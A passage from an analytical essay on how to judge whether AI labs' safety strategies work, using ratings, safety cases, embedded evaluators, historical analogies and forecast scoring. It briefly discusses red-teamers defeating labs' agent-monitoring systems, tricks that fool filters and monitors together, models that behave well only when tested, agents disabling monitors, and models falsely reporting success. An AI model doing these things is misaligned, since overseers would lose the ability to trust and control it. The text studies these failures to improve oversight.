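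Some labs may have followed Anthropic's example in weakening their commitments. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments. Competition could also explain this, if it was pushing every lab in the same direction. But anyone who credits Anthropic with the frameworks that other labs adopted after its own in 2023 and 2024 should, by the same standard of evidence, be willing to blame it if they weakened their commitments after it did in 2026.

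### Proposals to slow down together

Labs that won't pause alone might agree to slow down together. Amodei argued in September that safety work needed time to catch up with the models' abilities. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. A lab gives up very little by agreeing in public, so the next question was what exactly to limit.

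In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ over a text of n words, its perplexity is:

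exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. One that always gives it 1/5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. (Real models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.)

Perplexity is measurable and hard to confuse with good publicity, but it misses improvements made later in training. Labs usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, and then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity alone would give labs a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

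Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a lab could cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on ordinary text would therefore be infinite, and it would pass any such limit. An auditor would notice this trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Labs could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force and use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would be better than nothing, because even a temporary delay gives safety researchers more time, and labs could improve the rules as they went along.

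On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan wrote that labs rarely share such data, and that this was a response "in kind" to Pachocki. This is unusually clear evidence that one lab's openness led to another's, because Kaplan gave the reason and the two labs released the same kind of data within weeks of each other. In this case, however, OpenAI influenced Anthropic. The lab with the most careful reputation doesn't have to lead a race to the top. So far, the labs have exchanged only information and proposals. It would be a more important success if they adopted a limit and one of them then delayed a profitable model to comply with it.

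### Does a careful lab speed up the race?

Critics argue that a careful lab's success can leave safety researchers less time to prepare. The lab attracts researchers and investors who would have avoided a reckless one, and builds better models with their help. Its rivals then hurry to catch up, so powerful models arrive sooner. This has arguably happened before. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to be the first to build human-level AI. Some of its staff later left to found Anthropic, and all three companies now build some of the most capable models.

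Axios reported in February 2026 that the popularity of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had increased the pressure on OpenAI, which released a competing version of its own tool that month. But Altman had already ordered a "code red" in December 2025 to speed up development in response to Google. Anthropic's success probably sped up the race, but OpenAI would have had a strong rival in Google without it.

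The two chains can both be partly right, so their sizes matter. Suppose five rival labs each have a 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 5%. A careful newcomer adds 0.5% of its own. These are three possible results:

| | Each rival's risk | Total risk, including the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals ignore the newcomer | 1% | 5.5% |
| Rivals copy its safeguards, cutting their risk by a fifth | 0.8% | 4.5% |
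| Rivals copy its safeguards, but rushing then raises their risk by 15% | 0.92% | 5.1% |

In the last row, the newcomer is twice as safe as its rivals were at the start and has made them all safer, but the world is still slightly more dangerous than it would have been without the newcomer.

Anthropic's usual reply is that the race would happen anyway. If a sixth lab as dangerous as the first five would otherwise take the newcomer's place, the total without the newcomer would be 6%, and every row of the table would be an improvement. One employee, who joined in 2021, replied to a long critique that commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The employee disputed many of the critique's factual claims, citing knowledge that isn't public, and named a severe or willful violation of the company's safety policy as one possible reason to resign. Willingness to resign is some evidence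 of sincerity, but outsiders can't check the private knowledge, and people who had lost confidence in the company would be more likely to have left already.

An early investor similarly argues that Anthropic's founders would have had no trouble raising money elsewhere. Any single investor or employee may well have been replaceable. It is harder to argue that all of them were, because a lab that no safety-minded person had funded or joined would have been quite different.

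The reply about an inevitable race also creates a problem for hypothesis B. If rivals are so determined that Anthropic's models barely affect their speed, its safeguards might have little effect on them either. A defender can reasonably say that safeguards are different, because they are often cheap and rivals have no strong reason to refuse them. But rivals have more reason to refuse expensive safeguards, which might be necessary for the most dangerous models. *Two Anthropics* adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a more serious competitor for contracts.

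### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried to raise standards voluntarily. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Four years later, the industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to pledge to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In the early years, however, members largely reported on themselves, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

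Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's public records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, which cover the period before and after the programme began, and weighted the emissions by toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with what was normal for its size and type of business, then checked whether members of the programme improved faster than other chemical firms.

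Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also found that firms with higher emissions than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. A high-emission firm had more to gain from the programme's good name and could benefit from it without doing much. They concluded that it is hard for an industry to regulate itself without explicit sanctions.

Because the study compared members with other firms, it would not detect a race to the top in which the other firms copied the members' example and both groups improved. The public emissions records probably also pushed every firm to clean up. The result is therefore strong evidence that joining did not make firms cleaner than their competitors, but weaker evidence about whether the programme helped the whole industry.

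The programme may also have worked better for accidents than for pollution. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that it reduced accidents at members' plants. An explosion is hard to hide and costs the company a lot, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If AI labs are similar, we would expect voluntary standards to work better against failures that quickly embarrass the lab than against risks that fall mostly on other people.

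The trade association later required members to get outside certification. AI labs are moving in the same direction with their auditors, but the White House commitments are still voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no deadline for the auditors' work.

### Telling higher standards from higher speed

*Two Anthropics* proposes testing the race to the top by comparing how quickly safety practices and capabilities spread between labs. The comparison is necessary because the danger can grow even when safeguards are spreading faster than before. The paper judges that the evidence up to May 2026 showed capabilities spreading faster than safety practices.

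Suppose rivals used to match a leading lab's new capability after 12 months and the safeguard for it after 15, so their models went unprotected for 3 months. If they now match the capability after 4 months and the safeguard after 10, the unprotected period has doubled to 6 months. The leading lab could still truthfully describe the change as progress, because the safeguard arrives 5 months sooner.

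The most useful thing to measure would therefore be how long that unprotected period lasts for each dangerous capability at each lab. If Anthropic's success mainly raised standards, the period should get shorter, especially at the labs that lose the most staff and customers to Anthropic. If it mainly sped up development, new capabilities should arrive closer together while the unprotected period stays the same or grows. Outsiders would have to test the safeguards as well as record when labs announced them, because otherwise a lab could appear to shorten the period by announcing a weak safeguard.

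Knowing how each lab uses its resources would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. If a rival responded to Anthropic's success by moving computing power from building stronger models to testing them, that would be good evidence of raised standards, because the rival would have to give up some speed. Anthropic has published a first snapshot of its own figures. Researchers would need the same figures from other labs, over several years, to see whether Anthropic's success is changing those labs.

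## Scoring the reasoning: safety cases, ratings and audits

Outsiders can judge how a lab divides its computing power without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, and they can judge its reasoning in the same way. Judging the reasoning comes closer than any sales figure to testing hypothesis C, that the lab's strategy was sound. But whoever judges it may lack the expertise, information or independence to do it well.

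### How a safety case works

Companies in several dangerous industries have to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The table gives an invented example for an AI model that can answer a wide range of biology questions.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the model helps someone start a pandemic is no more than 1 in 100,000 a year |
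| Argument | Few people will try, a filter blocks most of them, a monitor catches most of the rest, and most of those it misses will fail anyway |
| Evidence | Experts' attempts to beat the filter and the monitor, and trials of how much the model helps beginners |
| Defeaters | Reasons the argument might be wrong, such as a trick that fools the filter and the monitor together |

Suppose ten people a year try to use the model this way. If 1% of them get past the filter, the monitor misses 1% of those, and 1% of the people it misses succeed, the expected number of pandemics is 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 a year. But this assumes that the filter and the monitor fail independently. If every trick that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, the monitor makes no difference and the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. The lab would have to answer this objection, perhaps by testing the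 monitor on requests that had already got past the filter, or withdraw the claim.

A critic can find this kind of mistake before anyone gets hurt. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which contain similar arguments. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

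METR judged the reasoning inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Nobody could use a sales figure to judge a lab's reasoning separately from its conclusion.

### The burden of proof

A regulator could let a lab release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or forbid the release until the lab shows that it is safe. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues for the second rule. The choice matters most when there is little evidence either way, because the lab can then release the model under the first rule but not the second.

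Under their proposal, regulators would set a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of harm. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for losing control of AI, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. By the rule of three, showing from track record alone that an annual risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 lab-years without an incident. The evidence would therefore have to come mainly from understanding the model.

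Wasil and colleagues describe three sources of such evidence: how the model behaves, how it works internally, and how the lab trained it. For example, a lab might have to show that its tools can distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one when both give identical answers. They acknowledged in 2024 that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

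If no lab can meet the standard, the rule amounts to a ban. Supporters may accept that, since a lab that can't show its model is safe arguably shouldn't release it. Opponents can reply that less careful labs in other countries would carry on. The standard also risks false precision. Nuclear engineers can model their reactors much better than anyone can model frontier AI, yet core-damage accidents have been several times as common as their usual estimates implied.

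### What happened to the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The design flaws behind the fire had existed for decades, and the aircraft had a safety case meant to identify such dangers.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into the loss and published the results in 2009. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the safety case and left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, hired as an independent adviser, approved the work without properly checking it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

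He traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for over 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. A good record had made them less careful, as it had at NASA before the Challenger accident.

Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would look for danger instead of reassurance. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote in 2011 that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She also found little good evidence that safety cases work better than other kinds of regulation.

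Britain's offshore oil record suggests that safety cases work but doesn't prove it. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made operators write safety cases, and no accident on that scale has happened on a British platform since. But Piper Alpha was the only such accident in the industry's first twenty years or so. At that rate, the chance of having none in the 34 years since the rule took effect in 1992 would be about 18%, even if safety cases made no difference.

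### Grades for nine labs

Unlike safety cases, which concern particular systems, ratings try to compare whole companies. The most detailed recent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety |
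|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The graders were seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each graded the domains they knew about and decided how much each indicator mattered. The Institute then averaged their grades within each domain and gave all six domains equal weight.

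The weights matter a lot for hypothesis C. Information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+, counts as much as existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling extremely capable AI. If only existential safety counted, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+. Anthropic can therefore get the top overall grade even if graders think poorly of its plans for avoiding catastrophe. Three members of the Institute's staff signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, which is consistent with accepting that it came first.

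The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and some of its indicators reflect this. Companies can gain credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, or for answering the Institute's own survey, which only five of the nine companies did this time. The Institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. A company could therefore improve its grade by publishing better documents without becoming safer.

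SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the companies' published safety frameworks. In 2025 it scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic at the top. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices in the twelve frameworks. That would be a real improvement if the company followed them, but SaferAI scores only what the documents say, and the Nimrod crashed despite having a documented safety case. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

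AI Lab Watch was largely the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who chose the criteria and weights and ranked Anthropic first. It was last updated in September 2025, so it doesn't reflect Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause or the more dangerous models that labs have built since.

All three ratings put Anthropic first, but they aren't all independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for one domain, and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for part of another. If SaferAI had misread a framework, the mistake could easily have affected the Institute's grades too.

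Low grades are probably more informative than high ones. A company can write an excellent framework and ignore it, but a company with no framework is unlikely to be following a careful plan in secret.

### Grades and revenue

The labs with the most revenue don't always get the best grades. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, but Anthropic has the better grade. Anthropic is ahead on growth, though. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, and got a D+.

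With so few labs, it is easy to find a pattern by choosing the right measure of success. If we ranked three labs by grade and by a measure unrelated to safety, the two rankings would match exactly one time in six. With all nine companies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Trying five measures of success would also make it much more likely that at least one looked significant.

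Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that safety brings in money, because rich labs can afford more people to run tests, write frameworks and answer surveys. The Institute also chose companies mainly because their models were very capable, so a careful lab that fell behind would probably not be on the list.

Following each lab over time avoids some of these problems. Anthropic got a C+ in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, although its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its revenue in all of 2025. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C while its revenue grew. The Institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which may explain some of the change. Neither lab's grade rose with its revenue, but two labs are too few to establish a general rule.

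### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside auditors can look at what a lab doesn't publish. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices, though on different terms.

| Evaluator and lab | Access and scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access assess risks from Anthropic's models | METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
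| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months studying whether models try to undermine safeguards | Two reports, with possible redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring later | Subject to OpenAI's rules on confidentiality and timing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
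| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Independent evaluators are supposed to see that information and give the public their conclusions. Among other conditions, they must have expertise in testing frontier models, own no shares in Anthropic, and not depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

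OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. From early December, Transluce's staff can study a few models, including their unedited written reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

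Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, which cover training, testing, internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect a model's plans to undermine its safeguards. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

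Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing, since it mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers. That may make models safer without giving outsiders much information about how safe they are.

### What the evaluators have found

On 5 November, after investigating for 11 weeks, METR announced its first results on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI that improves itself might become dangerous before anyone has suitable safeguards. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

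Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and to report that the redactions mattered.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, replied in a letter of 4 December that Anthropic wouldn't share it with the committee because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Withholding the evidence may well be good for safety, but readers then have to trust METR because they can't judge the evidence themselves.

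METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Disagreements like this are useful because they concern when a lab should start worrying, and people can have them before anything goes wrong.

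Other findings are about specific safeguards. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in which researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat a lab's system for monitoring its own AI agents. One METR employee found several new weaknesses at Anthropic in March, and two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found a number of new weaknesses at OpenAI in October. The labs' customers probably wouldn't have discovered these weaknesses, and a lab can fix them before a model exploits them.

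The OpenAI assessments have not yet produced results. Apollo has complained that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and outside researchers think the limits could prevent a definitive finding. If Apollo finds no sign that models undermine safeguards, readers will need to know whether it had enough access to detect such signs.

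### Can the evaluators be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

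METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free access to their models, which Gyges points out is worth a lot of money. But METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months from other sources, so it could presumably survive a quarrel with any one lab.

METR has also publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is some evidence of METR's independence, though it has so far agreed with the company that the risk was low. That independence would face a harder test if METR concluded that a very profitable model was too dangerous to keep using.

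These methods avoid some of the problems with judging a lab by its commercial success, but not all of them:

| Method | Can the scorer see tail risk? | Does the scorer depend on the lab? | Can the lab game the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial success | Hardly at all | Buyers and investors rely on much of what the lab tells them | Yes, by making models more capable |
| Safety case | Only dangers that somebody thought of | Usually, because the lab writes it | Yes, with optimistic assumptions |
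| Public ratings | Indirectly, through plans and published tests | For most of the information | Yes, by writing better documents |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly, by testing safeguards and looking for early signs | For access and permission to publish details | Less easily, but it can limit what they examine |

### The warning from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies had all three problems before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks combined thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate how likely the securities were to default. Investors who couldn't examine the loans relied on the ratings.

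Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. The rating agencies' models gave too little weight to the most important tail risk, a fall in house prices across the whole country. Banks could also take their business to a more generous agency, and they knew enough about the models to design securities that would just pass.

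Evidence from the 1970s suggests that who pays can affect a rating. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were paying, but rose to match them after it started charging issuers too.

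AI evaluators have less of a financial conflict of interest than the credit rating agencies did, since neither METR nor Transluce takes the labs' money for this work. But a lab still chooses its evaluators and controls what they see. If every lab hires its own auditor to meet the White House's deadline, the system will look much more like the credit rating system that failed before 2008.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested an alternative to the state's practice of letting factories choose and pay their pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that auditors hired this way routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors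 reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

A government or an industry fund could assign AI evaluators in a similar way. Their work would be harder to recheck, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe the way they can measure smoke from a chimney. But a second team could repeat some of the tests, or plant a known flaw in a safeguard to see whether the first team finds it.

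### Does good process prevent disasters?

Judging a lab's process is useful only if a better process makes disasters less likely. There is good evidence of this for ordinary accidents. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied California's random safety inspections of workplaces in dangerous industries. The workplaces chosen for inspection had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than similar eligible workplaces that were not chosen.

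Preventing ordinary accidents doesn't necessarily prevent disasters. In 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overflowed with fuel, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. An expert panel later found that BP had relied on its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its plants were safe. Protective gear and warnings about slippery floors can reduce that rate without making an overflow less likely.

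The US Navy offers perhaps the best example of a process that prevented disasters. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the last of them the USS Thresher, with 129 people aboard. It then set up the SUBSAFE programme, which requires documented evidence for every part that keeps water out or helps a flooded submarine surface. Since then, the Navy has lost no certified submarine at sea. The USS Scorpion, lost in 1968, had not been certified.

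At the old rate, we would expect about 21 losses in the 63 years since 1963. Submarines also improved in other ways, but even if those improvements alone had cut the rate by three quarters, the chance of no losses would have been only about 0.5%. This is much better evidence than the offshore record, because submarine losses had been common enough for their absence to be informative.

SUBSAFE also has a narrow purpose. Its engineers know how water gets into a submarine and can inspect every weld and valve that keeps it out. AI researchers don't know as much about how a lab could lose control of a model, so evaluators could check all of the lab's safeguards and still miss a failure that causes a catastrophe.

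## Scoring forecasts, near misses and insurance

The US Navy had been losing a submarine every three years before SUBSAFE, so it could tell that the program worked. Nobody can learn about AI catastrophes that way, but labs and their critics can forecast more frequent events and find out fairly soon who was right.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a model will pass a safety test. Two common ways of marking the forecast are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

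Brier score = (p − x)²

Logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, or ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

If the model passes, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a logarithmic score of −0.36. If it fails, the scores are 0.49 and −1.20. Scores closer to zero are better on both measures.

These are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) gives them as examples of strictly proper rules, under which any other answer does worse. With the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is q but states p should expect a penalty of:

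(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if p equals q.

Some sensible-looking scores don't have this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and x, someone who believed that a disaster had a 10% chance would expect a penalty of 0.18 for forecasting 10% and 0.10 for forecasting zero, so the rule would reward people for ignoring tail risks.

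Even a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster cares mainly about the score. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* describes a case in which an expert who will forecast again later does better by misreporting the first time. An AI lab has a stronger motive to misreport its forecasts, since it has much more to gain from reassuring investors than from a good forecasting record.

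### Why catastrophe forecasts are so hard to score

Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 1% a year. One forecaster correctly says 1%, and another says 0.1%. Their logarithmic scores for a single year would be:

| | Forecaster who says 1% | Forecaster who says 0.1% | Lead of the 1% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe (99% of years) | −0.010 | −0.001 | −0.009 |
| Catastrophe (1% of years) | −4.61 | −6.91 | +2.30 |

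The better forecaster's lead in logarithmic score grows by about 0.014 nats a year on average. That lead is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it must reach ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, before the record favours the better forecaster by 20 to 1. At 0.014 nats a year, that takes about 210 years.

Although the better forecaster scores higher on average, they are behind until a catastrophe happens. There is a 61% chance that none happens in 50 years, in which case the forecaster who underestimated the risk by a factor of ten still has the better score. The Brier score is even less helpful, because the better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.00008 a year.

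Forecasts of common events are much easier to score. Suppose one person gives a 30% chance that a lab will have a serious safeguard failure in any given month, another says 10%, and the first is right. The evidence for the first forecast over the second then grows by about 0.15 nats a month on average, so the likelihood ratio reaches 20 to 1 in only about 20 months.

### Stating in advance what would count

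A lab can use this by publishing what its safety strategy predicts about nearer-term events and what results would make it change the strategy. The table gives invented examples.

| Part of the strategy | Prediction for the next year | Result that would change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor watches the lab's AI agents | Outside testers will get a forbidden action past it in at most 2% of attempts | Above 10%, agents lose access to the lab's own code |
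| A filter blocks requests about bioweapons | Testers will find no trick that works on most questions | If they find one, the lab withdraws the model until it has a fix |
| Training makes models honest about their work | Models will falsely report success in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | Above 1 in 100, the lab delays its next model |

The useful predictions are those that the lab's critics would dispute. Suppose the lab is 90% confident that the filter will hold and its critics are 40% confident. The likelihood ratio is then 2.25 in the lab's favour if the filter holds and 6 in the critics' favour if it fails. Either result is much stronger evidence than the revenue in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 1.2. A lab that chose its own questions could pick ones everybody would get right, so it would be better to let critics choose some of them.

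The lab should also write down the stopping condition before it sees the result. NASA's engineers had no agreed amount of O-ring damage that would ground the Shuttle, so they could keep accepting a little more. Anthropic's original promise to pause was a stopping condition, but the company struggled to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds, and then dropped the promise. A lab could make crossings easier to detect by choosing conditions that somebody else can measure. It could also publish its estimate of the chance that it will hit each condition within a year. If it said 5% and then abandoned the condition just as a model approached it, the change would be harder to overlook.

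A lab could still pass all these tests and have a catastrophe, for example if its models behaved well only when they detected that they were being tested. The predictions are evidence about the strategy only to the extent that the same flaws would cause both the small failures and a catastrophe.

### A tournament on the end of the world

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting events over the next year or two. The organisers wanted to know whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether better short-term forecasters had different views about long-term risks.

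The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup on effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend a lot on how researchers ask for them. In a related survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds rather than a percentage.

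By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI had advanced faster than either group expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score achieved on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
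| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These four questions are all partly about whether AI would improve quickly, so the combined likelihood ratio in the experts' favour is much lower than the figure of about 65 they would give if they were independent. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some other subjects. For instance, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

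The correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk was also close to zero, so track records didn't settle the argument between the worried and the unworried. However, the test was not very powerful. It had 38 questions, and the essay *the forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes about 100 to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, which would also score well on catastrophes until one happened.

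The people most and least worried about AI had made largely similar forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators, so the results could hardly have shown which of them was right about extinction. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. It would probably be more useful to look for new questions on which the two sides disagree, such as how often AI agents will try to disable their monitors.

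### Scoring people against each other

Some questions can never be answered, such as how many lives a lab would have saved by holding back a model that it released. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reward careful forecasts on such questions. The organiser recruits people with good track records, divides them into two groups, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

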